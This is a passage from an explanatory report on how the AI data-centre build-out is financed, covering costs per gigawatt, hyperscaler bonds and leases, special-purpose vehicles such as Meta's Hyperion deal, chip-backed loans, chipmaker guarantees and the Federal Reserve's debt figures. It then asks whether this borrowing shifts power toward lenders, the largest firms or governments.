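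its yearly cost < chance of a cut-off each year × loss it would prevent

Suppose a cluster shared by several countries costs $50 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of damage if foreign providers withdrew. The cluster is worth its cost if those countries put the chance of withdrawal above 2.5 per cent a year. After the ICC sanctions, some governments may well think the risk is that high.

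Existing projects are often too small to keep a country's public services going. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for shared computing equipment, which it hopes will serve 300 users at five or more institutions by the third year. Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the university might be able to buy around a hundred, enough to run a few copies of an open-weight model for researchers.

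Europe has built shared machines on a larger scale. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to a partnership of European governments, has 11,912 processors from the American company AMD. A machine of that size could run many copies of an open-weight model in an emergency, if the governments had agreed in advance whose work would come first and had the software ready.

Governments that rent can also spread their risk. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", which includes using several suppliers and requiring software that can move between them. The ICC case suggests that these measures give little protection against a US order if all the suppliers are American.

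### How much bargaining power has hosting brought?

Hosting has brought countries investment, faster services and some control over where data is stored, but there is little evidence that it has given them power over AI developers. None of the studies and cases here includes a country that changed how a developer trained or released a frontier model by threatening a data centre on its territory.

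A host country has the most influence before construction begins. In data collected by Richardson and colleagues, 12 per cent of projects outside the United States met serious setbacks, often because of politics or regulation in the host country. A government that controls scarce land and electricity can ask for local jobs, reserved capacity or a contribution to the grid. But developers can build elsewhere, so the government cannot ask for too much unless its site is unusually good.

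In other industries, a host country's bargaining position often improves after construction. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has built a mine or an oil well, because it cannot take the investment home. Hugh Milward of Microsoft made a similar point about data centres in February 2026, when he told a British parliamentary committee that the company's infrastructure in Britain was "not on wheels" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026)).

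The comparison with mines has limits. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that quickly fall behind newer ones, and it might lack the staff and software to run them. It would also lose services supplied from elsewhere. Milward told the committee that only 1,800 of the about 10,000 AI services on Microsoft's cloud ran on models based in Britain, while the rest came from data centres abroad.

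A host gains more if the owner has put a large part of its total compute there and cannot easily replace it. No country outside the United States is yet in that position with a leading American company, though the United Arab Emirates may come closer as its campuses grow. The Netherlands has far more influence over AI through ASML than through the data centres it hosts.

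## How is the build-out paid for, and who owes what to whom?

Companies own most of the world's AI compute, but they no longer pay for all of it with their own money. The five hyperscalers together will probably spend more on buildings and equipment in 2026 than their businesses bring in. Bond investors, private funds, insurers and banks supply much of the rest, and some of them lend only because a chipmaker has promised to cover their losses.

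### What a gigawatt costs

An AI campus with one gigawatt of power capacity costs about $41 billion, according to an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*. The estimate scales up the cost of a campus a fifth as large. That 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion:

- $2.2 billion for the data centre itself
- $0.4 billion for power infrastructure, such as substations and the grid connection
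- $5.6 billion for IT equipment, mostly racks of AI chips

Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power. The rest can run about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, or roughly 84,000 chips at 72 per rack. About two-thirds of the money buys equipment that may be out of date in a few years, and the other third buys buildings and power connections that last much longer.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a higher figure of about $50 billion per gigawatt in October 2026.

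Van Nieuwerburgh projects that 183 gigawatts of new American capacity will be ready by 2032. Including early work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 per cent of US GDP a year. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, which had put the AI build-out at 2.8 per cent, gives averages of about 2.4 per cent for American railway investment between 1865 and 1890 and 0.8 per cent for the telecoms boom around 2000. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI build-out, because the railway figure counts money that companies actually spent, while much of the AI figure consists of plans that a shortage of chips or electricity could still stop.

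### Why the largest companies began to borrow

In 2020 Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment. In 2025 they spent more than $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. That would be the first time their spending exceeded their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they invest any of it.

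OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the March draft, and could not have financed projects of this size alone. They rent from hyperscalers, which can borrow cheaply because lenders trust them to repay.

Lenders want to know who has promised to pay to use a finished data centre, and for how long. Huang said that a gigawatt could bring in $40 billion a year, enough to recover the construction cost in about a year, before paying for electricity, staff and interest. But Cape Fear Advisors found that price only in contracts of three to six months. Contracts of about five years paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million per megawatt a year. At the lowest price, a gigawatt would earn $48.5 billion in five years, not much more than it cost to build. The builder may still choose the long contract, because it is much easier to borrow against.

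### Six ways to raise the money

A corporate bond is the simplest way to borrow. The company must repay investors out of all its earnings, even if the data centre stands empty. Stefan Hepp reports in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

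When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, the builder borrows the money to construct it and the hyperscaler promises to rent it for years. The builder's lenders rely on that rent, so they care more about the hyperscaler's finances than the builder's. The hyperscaler records no debt for the lease until the lease begins. The credit rating agency Moody's found that the hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets.

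A hyperscaler can go further by putting a single project into a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle's owners contribute some of the money and it borrows the rest, often from private lenders. The hyperscaler usually keeps a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls the result "shadow borrowing". The hyperscaler has taken on years of payments that work much like debt, but most of the debt itself belongs to the vehicle.

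Much of the lending to these vehicles is private credit, which comes from investment funds and insurers. These lenders can agree terms quickly and publish little about them. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected private credit to supply about $800 billion of the hyperscalers' funding between 2025 and 2028, more than two-thirds of all the debt they would need.

Some cloud companies borrow against their chips. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips, as a bank can repossess a car.

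Chipmakers also help finance their customers' purchases. They can invest in a customer in return for shares, or promise a lender that the chips will keep a certain value. The chipmaker then earns the profit on the sale but also shares the customer's risk.

Hepp estimates how much debt of each kind is outstanding.

| Type of debt | What the lender relies on | Who loses money first | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
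| Hyperscalers' bonds | All the company's earnings | Its shareholders | $520 billion |
| Project and data-centre loans | Rent from a particular site | The site's owners | $250 billion |
| Securities backed by infrastructure and other assets | Income from the assets | Holders of the junior securities | $60 billion |
| Private credit | Varies by contract | The borrower's owners | $200 billion |
| Loans to specialist cloud companies, secured on chips and other assets | Rent, and the value of the assets | The cloud company's shareholders | $35 billion |

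These total a little over $1 trillion, but the private-credit figure is only Hepp's estimate, because nobody can observe the whole market. The table excludes chipmakers' guarantees, which are too poorly disclosed to measure reliably, and leases that have not begun.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana combines several of these methods. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the deal, which works as follows:

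1. Meta started the project, with a planned capacity of about 2 gigawatts, as its only owner.
2. It sold 80 per cent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion.
3. The joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from investors in October 2025. The debt matures in 2049.
4. Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under five successive four-year leases.
5. At each renewal Meta may give up some or all of the campus. The venture then puts that part up for sale, and Meta must make up the difference if it fetches less than a guaranteed minimum.

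The last step is a residual value guarantee:

Meta's payment = guaranteed minimum − sale price, if the sale price is lower

Meta wanted to be free to leave after four years, while the lenders wanted 20 years of dependable income. The guarantee gives the lenders most of what a 20-year lease would have. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, which suggests that the agency expected Meta to pay whether it stayed or left.

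Debt makes up about 90 per cent of the project's $30 billion value. Meta's debt ratio, measured by book value, was 25 per cent at the end of 2025, but that does not yet include the future leases or the guarantee. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because, according to its filing, payments "are not probable". Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta is certain to owe either the rent or the guarantee at each renewal. It could also owe both in turn, if it rents for four years and then leaves.

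The $30 billion almost certainly excludes most of the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power infrastructure for 2 gigawatts would cost $26 billion, and the equipment another $56 billion. Hyperscalers usually buy the equipment with their own money and let outside lenders finance the buildings, so the lenders carry less of the risk that chips go out of date.

Beignet pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. On $27 billion, the extra point costs $270 million a year. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total extra cost at over $5 billion, which Meta will pay through higher rent. In return, Meta protects its credit rating and still looks like a software company, and investors pay more for shares in such companies. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this gain far outweighs the cost. That is hard to verify, since the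 deal is public and careful investors can add the commitments back. Meta has also bought the right to leave, which may be valuable if AI demand falls.

### How fast collateral loses value

Nobody yet knows what a used AI chip is worth. Lenders have financed aircraft and ships for decades and have long records of their resale prices, but they have no such record for AI chips. According to Hepp's article for Chicago Booth, faster models displace the old ones every two or three years.

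CoreWeave's lenders agreed to treat its chips as losing value evenly over six years, with nothing left at the end, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*. On that schedule,

value after t years = cost × (1 − t ÷ 6)

Technology may not follow such a schedule. Suppose new chips do twice as much work per dollar every two years. A buyer would then pay at most half the original price for a two-year-old chip, and

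value after t years = cost × 0.71ᵗ

The table compares the two for $100 of chips, together with a loan of $80 that the borrower repays evenly over six years.

| Years after purchase | Value on the lenders' schedule | Value if it halves every two years | Loan still to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83 | $71 | $67 |
| 2 | $67 | $50 | $53 |
| 3 | $50 | $35 | $40 |
| 4 | $33 | $25 | $27 |
| 5 | $17 | $18 | $13 |
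| 6 | $0 | $13 | $0 |

In this example, the even schedule is too generous for more than four years and slightly too strict after that. The lender is still fairly safe, because fast repayment keeps the loan from ever exceeding the chips' value by more than about $5. A loan on the same chips with nothing due until the sixth year would be far riskier.

A lender would rarely want to pull the chips out and sell them, because a rack needs power and cooling and seldom moves once installed. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, don't let the borrower sell its servers in the ordinary course of business. If a tenant leaves, the value of the collateral depends on what the next tenant will pay per hour. Cape Fear Advisors argues that this price lies between almost nothing, since an idle rack earns no money, and what the new tenant would spend to produce the same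 hour of computing itself.

There may be few possible tenants. Microsoft supplied 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, though the largest customer's share fell to 40 per cent in the first half of 2026. If several AI developers got into trouble at once, a lot of chips would need new users, and rents and resale prices would both drop.

### Who pays if the equipment loses half its value?

Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus can show how a loss spreads. In this hypothetical case, its owner borrowed 80 per cent of the cost and has repaid nothing when the equipment loses half its value.

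| | At the start | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Total assets | $8.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Debt | $6.56 billion | $6.56 billion |
| Left for the owner | $1.64 billion | nothing |
| Shortfall | none | $1.16 billion |

If the tenant keeps paying rent, the owner can keep paying the lenders despite the shortfall. The shortfall becomes an actual loss if the tenant leaves, the owner stops paying and the lenders sell the campus for $5.4 billion.

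Without a guarantee, the owner loses the $1.64 billion it put in and the lenders lose $1.16 billion, getting back about 82 cents for each dollar they lent. If someone has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least $6.56 billion, the guarantor pays the $1.16 billion and the lenders lose nothing, but the owner still loses its $1.64 billion. If the guaranteed minimum is only $6 billion, the guarantor pays $0.6 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $0.56 billion.

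The lenders become exposed once the fall in the equipment's value exceeds the owner's stake, which happens at

$1.64 billion ÷ $5.6 billion ≈ 29 per cent

If the equipment halved in value every two years, it would lose that much in the first year. If the owner had repaid $1.16 billion of the debt before the sale, the lenders would have been fully covered.

An 80 per cent loan on a whole campus, chips included, is more than hyperscalers usually take. Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing against buildings and power infrastructure at 70 to 80 per cent of their value. If the owner had borrowed 80 per cent against only the buildings and power infrastructure, it would owe $2.08 billion against assets worth $2.6 billion, and a fall in chip prices would not directly reduce the value of the lenders' collateral. The example is closer to a company that also borrows against its chips.

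In June 2026 two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, arranged for a new special-purpose vehicle to borrow $35 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth. Under this arrangement, Anthropic neither owns the chips nor records the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle could sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall on the debt. Investors in the senior notes rely mainly on Broadcom's promise, while those in the junior notes rely on the chips.

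Hepp sees a weakness in this arrangement. Broadcom would have to pay if Anthropic failed and the used chips sold poorly, but Broadcom's own chip business would probably be doing badly then too. Bond insurers had the same problem in the 2008 financial crisis, when they had guaranteed so many similar securities that the claims arrived together.

### When sellers finance their own customers

A chipmaker that invests in its customers, or guarantees their loans, helps create demand for its own chips. Economists call this circular financing. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal that commits it until early 2032 to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, and the promise made it easier for CoreWeave to borrow against them.

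Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but it has in effect swapped chips for shares, and no outside customer has paid anything yet. If the developer later finds enough customers, the shares may be a bargain. If the developer fails, the chipmaker has given the chips away, and its earlier sales made demand look stronger than it was.

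The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to judge. But sellers in many industries lend to their customers, which does no harm if the customers earn enough to repay them. Anthropic, at least, has large sales of its own.

The largest known guarantee is for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will lease. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $105 billion if certain defaults or insolvencies occur, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years, so the most Nvidia could owe at any one time may be less than that. If OpenAI became insolvent, Nvidia could lose a major buyer of its chips and owe money on the guarantee in the same year.

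### What the Federal Reserve counted

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its first close look at the debt behind the build-out. The three figures from its *Financial Stability Report* that drew the most attention measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures | Whose obligations or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing by October | All borrowers the Fed tracks |
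| Over $3 trillion | Future payments that companies do not record as debt | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
| Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to companies involved in the build-out | The largest US bank holding companies |

The debt issued by October was about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Advanced computing accounted for about 31 per cent of the year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. Outstanding public debt came to more than $1.1 trillion.

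The banks are exposed to large technology companies, data-centre builders, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electricity companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

Adding the three figures would count some of the same money more than once. Suppose Microsoft agrees to pay $1.5 billion in rent over 15 years, and the builder uses the lease to raise $600 million in bonds and $400 million from a large bank. The bonds belong in the first figure, the rent in the second and the bank loan in the third. Together they add up to $2.5 billion, although the builder would repay the bonds and the loan out of the $1.5 billion in rent.

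The $3 trillion is also a maximum. It includes more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays even if it no longer wants the goods. The Fed added up these payments without discounting them, so a dollar due in ten years counts the same as a dollar due today. At 5 per cent interest, a company could meet that later payment by setting aside

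$1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.61

Ordinary debt appears at roughly what it would cost to repay now, so the Fed warns against comparing the two directly. Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the debt on the seven companies' balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases made up $1.14 trillion and purchase contracts $1.93 trillion. Guarantees for other companies were $115 billion, or about 4 per cent. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantee after these filings, and including it would raise the share to about 7 per cent. So most of the $3 trillion is for things the companies expect to use. Some of it may have little to do with AI, since Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes energy and content.

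The Fed's main concern still holds with the smaller guarantee figure. A builder or supplier may have borrowed against a lease or order from one of these seven companies. If the demand disappears, the large company must either pay for capacity it cannot use or negotiate its way out and leave the builder or supplier unable to repay its lenders.

### Where losses would end up

Hepp tested what might happen if investors lost confidence in AI. In this scenario, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, about 6 to 13 per cent of the debt in Hepp's estimates. Lenders lose far less because a fall in a company's share price doesn't stop it from paying rent or interest. The scenario is an illustration, and Hepp attaches no probability to it.

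Private credit funds and specialised AI lending vehicles would bear the first permanent losses. Their money comes largely from pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. Banks usually have an earlier claim on the assets, so Hepp expects them to lose less than they did in 2008. The Fed describes the banking system as sound.

However, banks also lend to the private funds and to the vehicles, and the BIS economists point out that trouble could reach the banks through these loans. Two weeks after the Fed's report, the Bank of England gave a similar warning in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others.

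These losses could be slow to appear. Private loans rarely change hands, so no daily price shows when one has gone bad, and lender and borrower can agree new terms without telling the public. Many borrowers also plan to repay an old loan with a new one. A data-centre owner could make every payment for years and still default when its loan falls due, if its chips have aged and no lender will give it a new loan.

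## Does borrowing move power to lenders, to the largest firms or to the state?

Companies that borrow to build data centres give other people some control over them. Some writers expect lenders to decide who gets compute. Others think cheap credit will make the largest companies even stronger, or that governments will demand control in return for rescuing the industry. Governments may also be losing power, because growth, pensions and banks now depend on the data-centre boom.

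### What a loan agreement lets a lender decide

CoreWeave is publicly traded, so it has to publish many of its loan terms. It usually sets up a subsidiary for a group of customer contracts, and the subsidiary borrows to buy the chips. In March 2026 one of these subsidiaries arranged an $8.5 billion loan backed by chips and by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take nearly everything it owns and the shares in it. With few exceptions, they have no claim on the rest of CoreWeave.

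Lenders also have rights while the borrower is still paying. According to CoreWeave (2026), the loan's terms limit the subsidiary's freedom to borrow more, pay dividends, sell assets or merge. The subsidiary must keep about three months of payments and running costs in reserve, and protect itself against some changes in the cost of power. It must also repay early if control of the business changes hands. CoreWeave's founders hold shares with ten votes each, but if they sold the company, the buyer might need the lenders' consent or enough money to repay the loan.

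A $3.1 billion loan from May 2026 shows how lenders can step in before the borrower misses a payment. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the borrower has to keep this ratio at 1.35 or more:

debt service coverage = cash available for payments ÷ interest and principal due

If $100 million falls due, the agreement requires the borrower to have $135 million. With $120 million, it could pay in full but would still breach the agreement. Unless it fixed the breach, the lenders could demand full repayment immediately. The borrower would then have to ask for a waiver, and the lenders could ask for something in return, such as higher interest or a say in its next contract.

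Some loan terms affect CoreWeave's dealings with its customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of the company's loan agreements. Under one of them, CoreWeave can cut a customer's price or shorten the contract, but its loan repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to lower them. Several also contain a "cash trap", which sends money from a project to the lenders instead of to CoreWeave if a serious breach gives the customer a right to leave.

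Lenders have already been in the stronger position once. In 2024 CoreWeave broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan and had to ask Blackstone, its biggest lender, to amend the loan and waive the defaults, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by TipRanks. CoreWeave kept its chips and has since borrowed much more.

### Would a lender want to run a data centre?

Under a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025, xAI's lenders can take over the Colossus data centre if xAI defaults, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts they would want to take it over. About 9 per cent of AI chips fail each year, and a cluster's value depends on engineers who know its faults and may leave when the owner goes bankrupt.

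A lender gains by taking the chips only if

rent from new tenants − cost of running the site > what the borrower could still pay on easier terms

Suppose a borrower defaults, and the lender could take over the site, collect $600 million from new tenants and spend $250 million running it. The lender would end up with $350 million. If the borrower could still pay $400 million, the lender should renegotiate, and the borrower knows this. The borrower therefore has some bargaining power even after it defaults.

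When chips are scarce, a lender that seized a working cluster could easily find tenants and choose between developers. In November 2026 CoreWeave was charging more than $40 million per megawatt a year on short contracts, about twice its price on contracts of four or five years. The lender would probably choose whoever paid most, since its own investors want their money back. Lenders could therefore decide which company gets a cluster without wanting to influence what the company does with it.

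### Why a strong tenant can have more say than the lender

When Meta rents a campus from a special-purpose vehicle, lenders have little power to make Meta do anything beyond keeping its promises. Their agreement binds the vehicle, and they have a claim on the buildings, but Meta decides what to run there and, at Hyperion, whether to renew the lease every four years. The vehicle is expected to have only $1.12 of cash for each dollar of debt payments, a thin margin that lenders accept because they trust Meta to pay.

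Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, reads the company's filed contracts as giving customers most of the choices and CoreWeave most of the duties, while lenders rely on their claim to the assets. For example, OpenAI can cancel an order if an event beyond CoreWeave's control delays it by 30 days, and can reclaim any prepayment for services it did not receive. CoreWeave would still owe rent on the data centre, often for another decade.

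A dispute in New Mexico shows how much lenders depend on the tenant. In September 2026 Oracle, the tenant of the Jupiter campus, notified the developer that it wanted to defer payments if the campus was not ready in 2028. The *Financial Times* reported that $18 billion of loans for the campus were trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Oracle replied that such notices do not by themselves mean a project is late.

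A lender who loses confidence in a deal can often do little except sell. Funds run by Pimco, a large bond investor, put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one in April 2026. Schmedders (2026) reports in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that they had sold about half of each holding by late October. If many lenders sell at once, the next project has to offer higher interest, which may stop it, but no single lender decides this. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research suggesting that lenders who plan to sell a loan check the borrower less carefully, so a wider market for AI debt may weaken lenders' supervision of borrowers.

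Lenders have the most power over borrowers that regularly need new loans, such as CoreWeave, which must repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027. Even so, CoreWeave told investors that it would not issue unsecured debt at current interest rates, and that it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. By late November 2026, it had disclosed no cash trap, and no customer had ended a contract.

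The claim that borrowing moves power to lenders would be much stronger if a creditor replaced a company's managers, or took a cluster from one developer and rented it to another. It would be weaker if lenders kept granting waivers in a downturn because they did not want to take the chips.

### How credit favours companies that are already large

Interest rates on loans for the AI build-out depend mostly on who has promised to pay, according to figures in two articles by Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave* and *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026).

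| Debt | What the lender mainly relies on | Interest or yield |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's five-year notes | Meta | 5.85 per cent |
| CoreWeave's planned loan for a Meta contract | Payments from Meta, and the chips | 7 to 7.5 per cent |
| SpaceX's chip lease | SpaceX | 8.28 per cent |
| Turbine and equipment loans to Fermi, a campus developer | The equipment | 12.3 to 16.9 per cent |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 | CoreWeave | 17.9 per cent |

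The debts differ in length and security, so size does not explain the whole gap. The last figure is a market yield from late November, while the notes pay 9.75 per cent. But a company borrowing $10 billion would pay $585 million a year in interest at the lowest rate in the table and $1.79 billion at the highest.

CoreWeave can borrow at close to Meta's rate, but only to buy chips that will serve Meta. It pays more on loans backed by weaker customer contracts. In August 2026, it borrowed $2.6 billion for five years against contracts that last about three years on average. The interest rate on that loan is 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The floating-rate part of the Meta-backed loan is priced 2.25 points above the benchmark. The difference is $32.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed.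 CoreWeave therefore has a financial reason to offer its capacity first to a few very large customers, and a small developer with no credit rating has to pay more or wait.

Van Nieuwerburgh points out that frontier developers that rent from a hyperscaler in effect share its cheap credit. Suppose a developer would pay 12 per cent to finance a $10 billion cluster, and a hyperscaler would pay 6 per cent. The hyperscaler would then pay $600 million a year less in interest. It can keep part of this saving as profit and pass on the rest through lower rent, which leaves the developer better off renting than owning, but the hyperscaler owns the chips.

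Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that don't earn large revenue outside AI data centres. Feeley (2026) agrees in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, and expects strong companies that own electricity supplies to buy failed neoclouds cheaply. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, like CoreWeave, that specialise in AI chips. Musk has an interest in this view, because SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. He also overstates the problem, since CoreWeave was arranging another loan a month later, though it needed Meta's contract to get a good rate.

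Many apparently separate deals depend on a few large companies. Meta owns 20 per cent of Hyperion and 20 per cent of a campus in El Paso, Texas, and funds run by different investment firms own the rest of each. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for both projects' debt. Schmedders argues that if a large customer cut its spending plans, even without defaulting, investors could mark down several projects at once and lenders might refuse to finance new ones.

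The large companies would have some protection in such a downturn because they both own and lease data centres. A hyperscaler that needs less compute can move its work to its own sites and let the leases end when the contracts allow. The builders of the leased sites and their lenders would then take much of the loss.

### The chipmaker as financier

Nvidia helps decide which smaller cloud companies survive. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026 and has also promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. The promise applies only after CoreWeave has tried to sell to its own customers, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Sacra thinks Nvidia is offering this support to keep a friendly route to customers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are developing competing chips.

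Other projects are waiting for similar help. A $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore depends on a contract with Nvidia covering unsold capacity, which the two companies are still negotiating. Nvidia can in effect decide whether such a borrower gets its loan, without owning the data centre or lending the money.

This power is limited because Nvidia needs the cloud companies to keep buying its chips. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* raises the question of how many of them Nvidia can support. If several failed together, Nvidia might rescue the borrowers that owed it most, even if others used their chips better.

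Credit also helps companies other than the five hyperscalers. Apollo and Blackstone's vehicle for Anthropic borrowed $35 billion, so a developer with strong sales can get chips without renting them from a hyperscaler. But the debt needed a guarantee from Broadcom, another very large company. The argument that borrowing favours large firms would be much weaker if developers and neoclouds could borrow at similar rates without a guarantor.

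### Could a rescue give the state control?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for loans to build AI infrastructure. Such a guarantee would encourage lenders to lend more at lower interest. She withdrew the remark within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman then said that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though he thought governments might sensibly build AI infrastructure of their own. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout because, he said, the United States had several frontier developers and others could replace one that failed.

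Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, argued in 2026 that AI laboratories will eventually ask to be nationalised. A laboratory might do so if it could no longer borrow enough to keep up with its rivals. Public ownership would let it borrow on the government's credit, but the government would want to decide how the laboratory's models were used.

Governments have often taken control in return for a rescue. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, it forced out the chief executive and received about 61 per cent of the reorganised company. It sold its last shares in 2013, so the control was temporary.

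Recent public support for companies in the AI supply chain has brought less control than that:

- In August 2025 the US government agreed to take nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.
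- In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity.
- SB Energy, which is developing the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, had not yet signed a government funding agreement for its PORTS-Pike power plants in early December 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

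None of these gives the government control of a stock of AI chips. The companies that own most of the world's compute are less likely to need a rescue than neoclouds or developers, because their other businesses earn so much. If the US government had taken over CoreWeave at the end of 2025, it would have gained about 4 per cent of the world's compute. That is far more than public bodies usually own, but less than a fifth of Google's share.

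A government might also rescue the lenders instead of the borrowers. If it supported banks or insurers that had lent to data centres, it could gain influence over those lenders without any say over the chips. The argument that the state gains power would be stronger if a public loan or guarantee came with a right to reserve compute, approve customers or replace managers, and weaker if the rescue came on easy terms.

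Sacks's answer to OpenAI works if one developer fails while the others stay healthy, because the government can then refuse to help or set harsh conditions. But if the same few customers support most of the industry's debt, as Schmedders argues, many companies could get into financial trouble at once. The government might then need the rescue to happen almost as much as the companies did, and would be in a poor position to demand control.

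### Does the boom make governments reluctant to regulate?

AI-related spending accounted for more than half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026), published by the advocacy group Better Markets. That figure probably overstates how much the economy relied on this spending, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and imports do not add to its output. A sharp fall in construction would still hurt growth and probably tax revenue.

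Pension plans and the largest banks are exposed to the boom too. An official who proposes a costly safety rule, or a limit on lending to data centres, therefore has to consider what happens if investors panic. This matters even if no company lobbies or threatens anyone, as long as the official expects the rule to make share prices fall and voters to blame the government.

This dependence is real, but that does not mean any official has changed a decision because of it. The Trump administration opposes most regulation of AI, but it has other reasons to, including competition with China, so its policy does not show whether the dependence influences officials. A record of officials dropping or delaying a rule because they feared for growth or the banks would be better evidence. Another test would be whether regulators act less often after AI shares fall.

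Two decisions in 2026 count against the strongest version of the argument, because they show that US officials were willing to act against AI companies' commercial interests when they thought national security was at stake. In June, during the boom, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. In November it tightened the rules on exporting chips and on renting them to Chinese companies, although the companies that supply the AI build-out had lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and the middle of that month.

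They may be more cautious about rules with less urgent aims, such as fair access to compute or limits on debt. The June order also did the industry little harm, since it removed two models for 19 days and stopped no construction. An order that idled several large data centres would be a harder test, because their owners might miss payments to lenders.

### What happened after the railways and telecoms failed

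American railway companies borrowed heavily in the late nineteenth century, and many built competing lines that had too little traffic. After a financial panic in 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a business that cannot pay its debts. Bankers, above all J. P. Morgan, reorganised many of these companies. Creditors accepted lower interest payments and took shares in place of part of what they were owed, and the old shareholders had to contribute cash or lose their stake.

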